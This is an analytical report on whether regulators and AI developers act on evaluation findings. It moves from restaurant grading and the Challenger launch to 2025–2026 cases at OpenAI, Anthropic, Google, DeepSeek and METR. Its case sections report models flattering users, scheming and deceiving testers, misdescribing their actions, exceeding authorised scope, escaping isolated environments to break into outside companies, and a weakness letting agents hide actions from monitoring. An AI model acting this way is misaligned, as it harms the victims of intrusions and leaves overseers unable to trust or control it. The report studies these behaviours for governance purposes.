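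### Publishing the results

A regulator that can't or won't impose penalties can publish its findings and rely on customers to act on them. Los Angeles County tried this after a local television station used hidden cameras to film dirty restaurant kitchens in November 1997. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners rarely saw the results. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card after its next inspection, and cities within the county could require restaurants to put it in the window.

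This case is useful because officials learned nothing new about any restaurant, and the grade cards only changed who else could see the result. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, restaurants' tax records and hospital admissions before and after the cards were introduced. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

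Scores could have risen because inspectors graded more generously once a bad grade could hurt a business. To argue that kitchens had really become cleaner, Jin and Leslie relied heavily on hospital figures showing a fall in illness.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) dispute that the grades caused this fall in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They added more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. Southern California had suffered an exceptionally large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen anyway. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent improvement.

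Their objection is convincing, because a grade card in Los Angeles can't explain fewer infections in a county without one. It removes the best evidence that higher scores meant cleaner food, though it doesn't prove that the cards had no effect on kitchens. Diners' response to the grades is a separate finding. Public disclosure apparently gave restaurants a reason to want an A, which they could get by cleaning the kitchen, cleaning it only when they expected an inspector, or persuading the inspector to be lenient.

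Restaurants already had some reason to protect their reputations before the cards were introduced. A later paper, *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene* (Jin and Leslie, 2009), found that belonging to a chain encouraged good hygiene, although franchised branches tended to free-ride on the reputation of the rest. The cards still improved hygiene further. Disclosure may therefore improve a company's conduct considerably even if the company already cares about its reputation.

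Leslie doubted that the lesson would apply everywhere. He worried that health insurers with a report card might work towards the best grade even if it measured the wrong things (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). There was already evidence of this in medicine from New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon in the early 1990s. The states made some allowance for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who thought the allowance too small could improve the figures by avoiding the sickest people.

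*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used records of elderly patients across the country to compare the two states with others that had no report cards. It included everyone who had a heart attack, as well as those who had surgery, because surgeons can turn down patients for an operation but can't affect who has a heart attack.

After the report cards were introduced, surgery shifted towards healthier patients. One benefit was that the sicker patients who did have surgery were more likely to go to hospitals suited to them. Overall, though, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, mainly for sicker patients. The published death rates could look better while heart patients as a group did worse. Dranove and colleagues measured only the early years, and the harm might have shrunk as states got better at adjusting for risk.

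### A warning before the launch

Most of these studies concern repeated decisions, where a regulator can learn from average results across many cases. Releasing a frontier AI model looks more like launching a shuttle, because a few people have to decide once, with limited data and a date already set.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the forecast was below freezing. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared the cold would make the rubber too stiff to stop hot gas from escaping. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. On that flight, gas had got past a seal and left more soot than on any other.

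NASA's managers challenged the evidence because gas had also escaped past a seal on a flight at 75°F, which made the link with temperature look doubtful. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. The senior executive present told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and four managers then approved the launch over the objections of the engineers in the room. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

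The evidence was stronger than it looked that night. The discussion compared the temperatures of flights on which seals had suffered damage, and those flights were spread over the range from 53°F to 75°F. It left out the flights without damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted both. Seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If seven damaged flights had occurred at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four cold ones is about 0.3%. (This flatters the data a little, because anyone drawing the line after the accident knew where to draw it.)

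In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) later used data from the earlier flights to put the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F at 13% or more. They calculated that waiting for 60°F would have cut it to about 2%. A short delay is far better than a 13% chance of losing a crew and a shuttle, so it is hard to believe that NASA would have launched if its managers had accepted that estimate.

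A better graph might have saved the crew, which supports the information view. But the participants also disagreed about who had to prove what. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that they had felt obliged that night to prove the launch unsafe, whereas in earlier reviews they had been expected to show that the shuttle was ready. Under the usual rule, their uncertain data would have been enough to stop the launch.

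In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) concludes that the managers largely followed NASA's rules and believed the launch was acceptable, rather than knowingly putting the schedule ahead of the engineers' safety concerns. Engineers had found damage to the seals as early as 1981. Over the following years, engineers and managers together analysed each new case, judged the risk acceptable, and flew again. Each safe return made the next damaged seal seem more normal, which Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. By 1986, the engineers who wanted to stop the launch were arguing against earlier judgements they had helped to make, with data that fell short of their own usual standards.

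Vaughan's account explains more than the simpler story, particularly why the engineers had approved earlier flights with the same fault. It still leaves a role for pressure, since NASA had promised a launch rate it could barely sustain and Thiokol depended on NASA for its contract. But if Vaughan is right, replacing a few reckless managers would not have been enough, because the people who overruled the warning thought they were behaving responsibly.

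Her argument also raises a concern about METR's reviews of Anthropic, in which METR took some reassurance from weeks or months of public use without a major incident. That record is evidence about the model in use, just as the shuttle's safe returns were evidence about the shuttle until the conditions changed. A developer that treats each uneventful release as evidence that a more capable successor is safe could repeat NASA's mistake without anyone hiding a finding.

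### Information that nobody intends to use

People at NASA argued about the data, but Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*, describe organisations that gather information and then decide without it. They observe that people often collect evidence after they have more or less made a decision, and ask for more information while ignoring what they have. They attribute this to modern organisations' admiration for rational choice, which makes a manager who commissions studies look competent whether or not the studies affect anything.

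Some of this behaviour is sensible. People monitor their surroundings for surprises even when they have no particular decision to make, and a manager caught unprepared will be criticised more than one who paid for an unnecessary report. Feldman and March interpret how organisations behave using earlier case studies, so they can't say how common purely symbolic information is.

Their argument is a reason not to judge an AI developer by the length of its system cards. A company might run hundreds of tests to look for reasons to delay, to get early notice of new dangers, or because customers and officials expect a responsible company to publish a system card, and the card would look the same in each case. It is more informative to know whether somebody had the authority to stop the release, and whether they had said beforehand which results would make them use it.

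### What carries over to AI developers

The auditors' conflict of interest is the problem that applies most directly to AI, since an evaluator whom a developer selects and pays has similar reasons to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues mention one change for more complex work, which is that auditors may have to stay for more than a year if they take a long time to learn a client's accounts. Evaluators may also have to stay longer, because they must understand a developer's training systems.

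The lesson about penalties probably applies to AI developers too. A developer that never faces unwelcome consequences for its results has little reason to respond to another evaluation, just as a plant at twice the legal limit had little reason to respond to another inspection. More testing could still help the company's own staff, but the inspection experiment suggests that testing alone may not change much.

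Disclosure probably works less well for AI than for restaurants, because diners avoid a dirty kitchen to protect themselves, while the victims of a dangerous model may not be its customers. The experience with surgeons applies more closely to AI. If the public judges developers by a few published scores, a company can improve those scores by training for the test or choosing which tests to report, much as a surgeon could improve theirs by choosing patients.

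Gujarat's reform also depended on an agreed measurement. A second team could return to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, use the same method and compare the result with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Most catastrophic risks from AI have no equivalent measurement. Two honest teams can get very different scores from the same model, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Paying evaluators for agreement with a second team would work only if both teams first agreed on how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and it could lead both to make the same mistake.

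There are also too few frontier developers for an experiment like Gujarat's. If a regulator randomly gave three companies a new kind of auditor and left three others alone, one unusual product launch could decide the result. A small market may, however, make it harder for a dishonest evaluator to hide. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in such markets, but they cite America's financial auditors and credit-rating agencies as evidence that reputation hasn't kept reports reliable without oversight.

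Finally, a textile plant in Gujarat used much the same equipment from one audit to the next, so a report on one season's pollution still gave some information about the next season's. Plant operators also had two years to learn that the new auditors were honest. A frontier developer may release several models in that time, and an accurate report on one model can arrive when the company is already selling the next one.

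## What developers did with their findings in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can't run Gujarat's experiment on AI developers, but they can compare decisions that developers have already made. They can ask the same questions about each one: what someone found and how sure they were, which rule applied, what the company did and what it gave up to do so, and whether it would have done the same without the finding.

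### A warning that OpenAI overruled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI treated this as a safety problem, partly because so many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests looked good before the launch, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model at length, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly told them to look for flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company considered holding the update back based only on the testers' concerns, but decided to launch it.

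The user trial could easily have missed the model's flattery, because it measured whether users liked the model, and people who enjoy flattery rate it highly. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

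OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of a fault could affect many people.

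Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its metrics over its testers' judgment. This supports the governance view, because the testers had warned the company, but its rules didn't require it to act on the warning. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered risks from malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination, but mainly to track progress.

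The warning was vague, though. It didn't identify flattery as the problem, and it conflicted with all the company's quantitative results. In the decision model's terms, this was a weak positive result at a company that released by default. Either a test for flattery or a rule that let uneasy testers block a release would probably have stopped the update.

OpenAI had little to lose by spending another week looking into its testers' doubts, since GPT‑4o was already on the market and this was one of a series of routine updates. An OpenAI employee had boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to the model so quickly, though one post doesn't show that haste caused the mistake.

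OpenAI afterwards changed the rule, promising to block launches over problems such as deception even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good.

### A risk that Anthropic could not rule out

A month later, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 after inconclusive biological tests, which included probing by experts and trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reports that the results could not rule out the level of help at which the company's policy required ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model needed those safeguards, but adopted them because Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests than the previous model.

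Anthropic adopted these safeguards as a precaution, before it knew whether the model needed them. The company pointed out that its policy allowed it to release a model under a stricter standard without being sure the model required it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had uncertain evidence, but they placed the burden of proof differently. OpenAI's testers had to make a case for stopping, so doubt favoured the launch. At Anthropic, doubt favoured the safeguards because staff had to show that the danger was absent. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic could add safeguards and still launch, while OpenAI would have had to withhold its update. But, as with Challenger, the burden of proof seems to have mattered as much as the quality of the evidence.

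The tests on Opus 4 may have changed little. Anthropic had started preparing the safeguards around the time of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, because it expected the next models to need them. It was therefore probably acting on a forecast based on earlier results. The last round of tests could still have mattered if the results had reassured Anthropic enough to launch without the safeguards.

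Anthropic reported no delay, but the safeguards have had continuing drawbacks for the company. In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic's biological protections are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

According to the Opus 4 system card, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of the model inside or outside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception would help it. Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour. The company trained the model further and released a later version that it judged about as prone to deception as other models already in use.

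Anthropic said Apollo's findings were part of the reason for the extra work. But it also had its own evidence, and developers normally keep training after an early version, so Apollo's advice may not have been decisive. Anthropic didn't defy the advice either, since Apollo had tested a different version from the one customers got. The weak point is that Anthropic relied on its own tests to decide it had fixed the problem.

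### Releases that are hard to take back

OpenAI could restore the old GPT‑4o within a day, but it could not have recalled the open-weight model it planned to release in July 2025, because anyone can copy such a model once its weights are public. On 11 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was delaying the following week's launch to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said it wanted to be careful because it could not take the weights back.

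As far as the public record shows, no finding prompted this delay. OpenAI waited so that it could gather more information before making an irreversible decision. Under the decision model, this is the right choice when a mistake would be serious and a test might change the answer. OpenAI's researchers also examined what a malicious user might do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI considered below its High threshold in both areas. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, about three weeks late.

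It is hard to say what the results changed, because OpenAI had always intended to publish the model and then did. It might have kept the weights private if the results had been alarming. Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay, since Altman had already postponed the model in June, saying that the research team had done something unexpected and needed more time.

Anthropic gave up more by delaying the general release of Claude Mythos. Amodei said the company first had models of this class in February 2026 and didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. In between, it let only a small group of partners use them for cyber defence. In a post that Constantin quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

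Anthropic's decision to restrict a valuable product is probably the best case for the information view. The evidence was clear, because successful hacking demonstrates the ability directly. Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold that February, so the company doesn't seem to have been keeping a specific promise. It apparently acted because of what it had learned about the product.

However, Anthropic gave up less than the four months suggest, because even a harmless model needs some weeks of testing and preparation between the end of training and launch. It also benefited from the wait, since its partners could fix their software and Anthropic could show large customers what the model could do. A company that had to choose between a full release and no release might have been less willing to wait.

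The restriction gave defenders with early access several months to find and repair software flaws before another developer's model had a similar ability to exploit them. In October, Anthropic said that GLM‑5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at this.

### Pauses after a break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in a supposedly isolated environment. The agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Nobody could dismiss the finding as an artefact of an unrealistic test, because it came from the company that had been attacked.

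On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing its AI training. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), the company paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

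OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early signs of Critical cyber capability in Astra as well as the break-in. The framework's rule for Critical models helps explain the restrictions on Astra, but the break-in is a likelier reason for pausing other training. The signs and the break-in came within weeks of each other, though, and either could have led OpenAI to pause.

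A second escape followed in September. An agent in training, which OpenAI believed had no internet access, contacted another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October.

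During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. It had removed some of the environments' internet connections after July but kept others for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it trusts its safeguards.

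OpenAI could have run a test like this one before either escape. It had the agents and the computing power, and it knew by July that isolation could fail. It seems to have taken the September incident to make the company look harder, and what it found then justified a stricter rule.

Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also described several weaknesses on 22 October that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

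### The model that OpenAI held back

While training was still paused, OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model deceived more than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them first.

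Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT‑6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and reporting honestly. Jain's statement didn't define the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

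The decision resembles the one about GPT‑4o, but with the opposite result. Both models had qualities that users would like and behaviour that worried staff. By 2026, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and its tests measured the problem instead of relying on testers' impressions. Both changes would have made it easier to decide against a launch. Agents that ignore their permissions can also do more damage than a model that flatters users.

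Public pressure had also grown. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that news of the delay came a week after OpenAI paused training and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. A cynic could conclude that OpenAI wanted to look responsible before the meeting.

That explanation has two problems. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen the timing. OpenAI also withheld only one model. It kept GPT‑6 Astra on the market, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) later included a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT‑6.1 Sol, in a price comparison. Publicity alone doesn't explain why OpenAI would withhold this model and sell related ones, but the test results do, at least if the related models did better on the same tests. Having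 other models to sell also meant that OpenAI gave up less by withholding this one than it might seem.

### Companies that showed less

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its V3.2 model in December 2025. The technical report describes the model's training and benchmark performance but gives no results from safety tests.

That could mean that DeepSeek ran no tests or that it didn't publish the results. It has published safety results before, in a peer-reviewed paper on its earlier model R1 that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek evidently can test its models and will report the results when somebody with influence over publication asks.

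DeepSeek also received an outside warning two months before it released V3.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The center has an interest in making American models look good, but the gap is very large. DeepSeek published no comparable figures for V3.2, so its customers couldn't tell whether it had tried to close the gap.

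DeepSeek's silence about V3.2 doesn't prove that it ignored a finding. It may have looked and found nothing alarming, or found something and fixed it. If it chose not to look, that is a different kind of governance failure, and better evaluation methods wouldn't have helped because the company would not have used them.

Google published much more about the models it released in autumn 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing, efforts to draw out hidden abilities, and the possibility that the model deliberately did badly on tests. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* says that the report is 217 pages long and that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various risk thresholds. He was frustrated that he couldn't work out what many of the scores meant. He also objected that Google sometimes changed which earlier model it compared Argon with, so that Argon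 always came out ahead.

Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that Google at first limited the model to a small group of trusted testers and said it would wait for US government agencies to finish testing before a wider release. Google released the model more widely about two weeks later. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* reports that Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at the end of October and again offered it first to selected companies that work on cyber defence.

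Google did act, then. But a company that releases every powerful model in stages may not be responding to anything it found in a particular one. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their strongest models in a similar way, and Google could have copied them without reading its own test results. Staged release may instead be a sensible response to findings about this whole generation of models. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing what result would have made Google keep Argon restricted for longer.

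Leicht's point that alarming abilities can serve as advertising applies here too. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google's announcement, presents the model's cybersecurity skills as one of its main attractions. A limited release to defenders is therefore a weak test of how much Google would sacrifice for safety.

Google's handling of a test in May 2026 is a clearer case of silence. Gemini broke into three companies during the test, which measured its hacking ability. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. It may have corrected its test environment and warned the companies in May, but until the disclosure the public had no way to know that anything needed correcting.

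### Whether incidents explain the pattern

These events suggest that developers may act when something goes wrong in public, regardless of what their tests showed or their rules required. If so, warnings would have little effect until an incident occurs, and a strong response would soon follow. Neither the information view nor the governance view puts this explanation first.

GPT‑4o fits well. Testers' doubts didn't stop the launch, but user complaints helped to reverse it within days. OpenAI's training pauses also fit, since both followed escapes, as do the disclosures of summer 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Anthropic must already have had the records of those runs, so news of the Hugging Face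 break-in may well have given it a reason to review them. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August.

The explanation doesn't fit several release decisions. No public incident forced Anthropic to adopt stricter safeguards for Opus 4 or to restrict Mythos, and none preceded OpenAI's decision to delay its open-weight model. In each case the company acted on what it knew or on what it feared it didn't know. Incidents did more to change how companies train and test their models, perhaps because frontier safety frameworks have mostly focused on the dangers of a finished model.

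The effects of incidents are also hard to separate from those of data and governance. In the decision model, an incident can raise the estimated probability that an AI model is dangerous, as any finding can. It can increase what the developer stands to lose, because victims, journalists and legislators are now watching. And if it makes every developer more cautious, each loses less by waiting. Incidents may prompt action simply because they change all three factors at once.

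OpenAI's two escapes offer a rough way to separate the effect of information from that of publicity. The July incident did much more harm and got more attention, so if publicity were the main cause, it should have led to the stricter response. But OpenAI removed only some of its internet connections after July, and it cut the rest after the September escape, in which an agent merely reached a chatbot. The September escape provided new evidence that the first repair had failed, and tests then showed how widely. This favours the information view. Pressure had also been building all summer, though, so a small incident in September may have had as much political weight as a larger one in July.

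An incident that stayed secret would be a better test, because the company would have the information without the publicity. Google's break-ins in May are close to such a case. An auditor with access to Google's dated internal records could find out whether the company changed its testing in May, which would mean the information was enough, or waited until the newspaper called in September, which would mean publicity prompted the change.

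Relying on incidents to prompt action would be a poor safety policy in any case. OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face incident because the damage was limited and other people could repair it. Frontier safety frameworks mainly address events that would kill thousands of people, so acting only after one occurred would be too late.

### What the public record leaves out

Much of the evidence that AI companies have shown restraint comes from the companies themselves, which want credit for it. Amodei included the Mythos delay in a list of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's conduct over a leaked AI safety bill. When Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, he linked to his own list as support.

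The list may be accurate, but Amodei chose what to put on it. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says it doesn't always, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders don't notice. Nobody has published a similar list of times when Anthropic chose revenue instead.

Companies also estimate the costs themselves. In late November, Anthropic put off training its next model and described its delays as costly, yet its shares rose by 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, so the price may have risen for other reasons. But if investors or customers reward a developer for looking careful, it has gains to weigh against its lost sales.

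Developers also show restraint that the public doesn't see. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can delay a launch unnoticed if it never announced a date, and developers may have quietly abandoned other models after bad test results. If so, a count of public cases would make developers look less responsive than they are.

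Ignored warnings are hard to see for a similar reason. The doubts of OpenAI's testers became public because the update failed and the company explained what had happened. If users had put up with the flattery, those doubts would probably have stayed inside the company, along with any others it overruled before a successful launch. The absence of such cases from the public record makes developers look more responsive than they are. Nobody knows which omission is larger, so the known cases can't show how often developers act on their findings.

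In at least one case, a developer restricted a valuable model on clear evidence, though no specific rule required it. In at least one other, a developer ignored a vague warning even though waiting would have done it little harm. The table covers the same questions for each case. Its last column is a judgement about what the company would otherwise have done, and most of its entries could change if internal records became public.

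| Case | Finding, and who made it | Certainty | Rule that applied | Response | Cost to the company | Did the finding make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI's testers felt the model was "off"; users later complained of flattery | Low before launch, high after | None that made behaviour block a launch | Launched, then withdrew the update within days | Small | Testers' doubts no; users' complaints yes |
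| Claude Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help with biology | Low | Policy allowed stricter safeguards as a precaution | Launched with ASL-3 | Engineering work and some lost sales | Probably, though earlier results mattered more |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4 | Apollo and Anthropic found frequent deception | High for that version | No known fixed threshold | Trained the model further | Unknown | Partly; more training was likely anyway |
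| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | No known finding before the delay; later tests were reassuring | Moderate | Framework thresholds | Delayed, tested and released | About three weeks | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos, February–June 2026 | Anthropic found strong hacking ability | High | No known cyber threshold | Gave access only to defenders until June | Up to four months of general sales | Probably yes |
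| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Hugging Face detected a break-in; OpenAI had early evidence about Astra | High for the break-in, lower for Astra | Framework for Astra; no known threshold for the break-in | Paused some training and moved resources to safety | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Yes, but the two causes coincided |
| OpenAI's September 2026 pause | OpenAI found that an agent had reached the internet | High | No known threshold | Paused, tested its defences and cut internet access | 11 days | Yes |
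| GPT‑6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's tests found deception and unauthorised actions | Fairly high | 2025 promise to block launches over behaviour | Shelved the release | A flagship launch, softened by other models | Probably, under strong public pressure |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | No published safety results; a US agency had criticised earlier models | Unknown | No known commitment | Published the weights | None visible | Impossible to tell |
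| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, autumn 2026 | Google could not rule out some thresholds for Argon | Mixed | Google's framework | Released both in stages | About two weeks for Argon | Unclear; staged release had become common |

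## What followed when METR assessed Anthropic in 2026

In most of these cases, outsiders knew only what a company told them afterwards. But between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data so that METR could estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could not make Anthropic act on the estimate, so the episode is a fairly close test of what good outside data achieves without outside enforcement.

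METR worries that if AI systems greatly speed up work on their successors, extreme and risky capabilities could appear suddenly. A developer would then have less time to test each model and build protections before the next one arrived.

### A threshold at double speed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provisionally defines the early-warning threshold for this danger as a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

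Crossing the threshold would not have forced Anthropic to stop. The company planned to respond only with more security research, testing and reporting, and it was already inviting outside reviews.

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

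The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out its uncertainty, which mattered a lot because the estimate was so close to the threshold. Karnofsky had argued that the old policy's promise to pause put staff under pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. That promise was gone by August, yet Anthropic still published only the more reassuring part of its view. One sentence is weak evidence, and the company may have had commercial reasons for not revealing how close the estimate was. But it suggests that removing a penalty isn't enough to make a company candid.

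### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work done from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

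They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. The two Anthropic researchers whom METR considered best informed on the subject met them frequently and did some of the analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's full list. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

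METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic invited its own evaluator, much as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors, but it had no fee to withhold. It could still refuse METR access next time, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged this risk when criticising the redactions.

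METR's access was incomplete. It worked from records and interviews, and it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result, but outsiders still can't verify the split.

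### How METR reached its estimate

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is easy to tell whether the model succeeded. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

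The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. The trend would have looked weaker to someone who followed only Anthropic's products.

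The interval understates the uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for other choices in the analysis. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

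METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

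In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight. An employee who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for the same training run, and the experiment may fail anyway.

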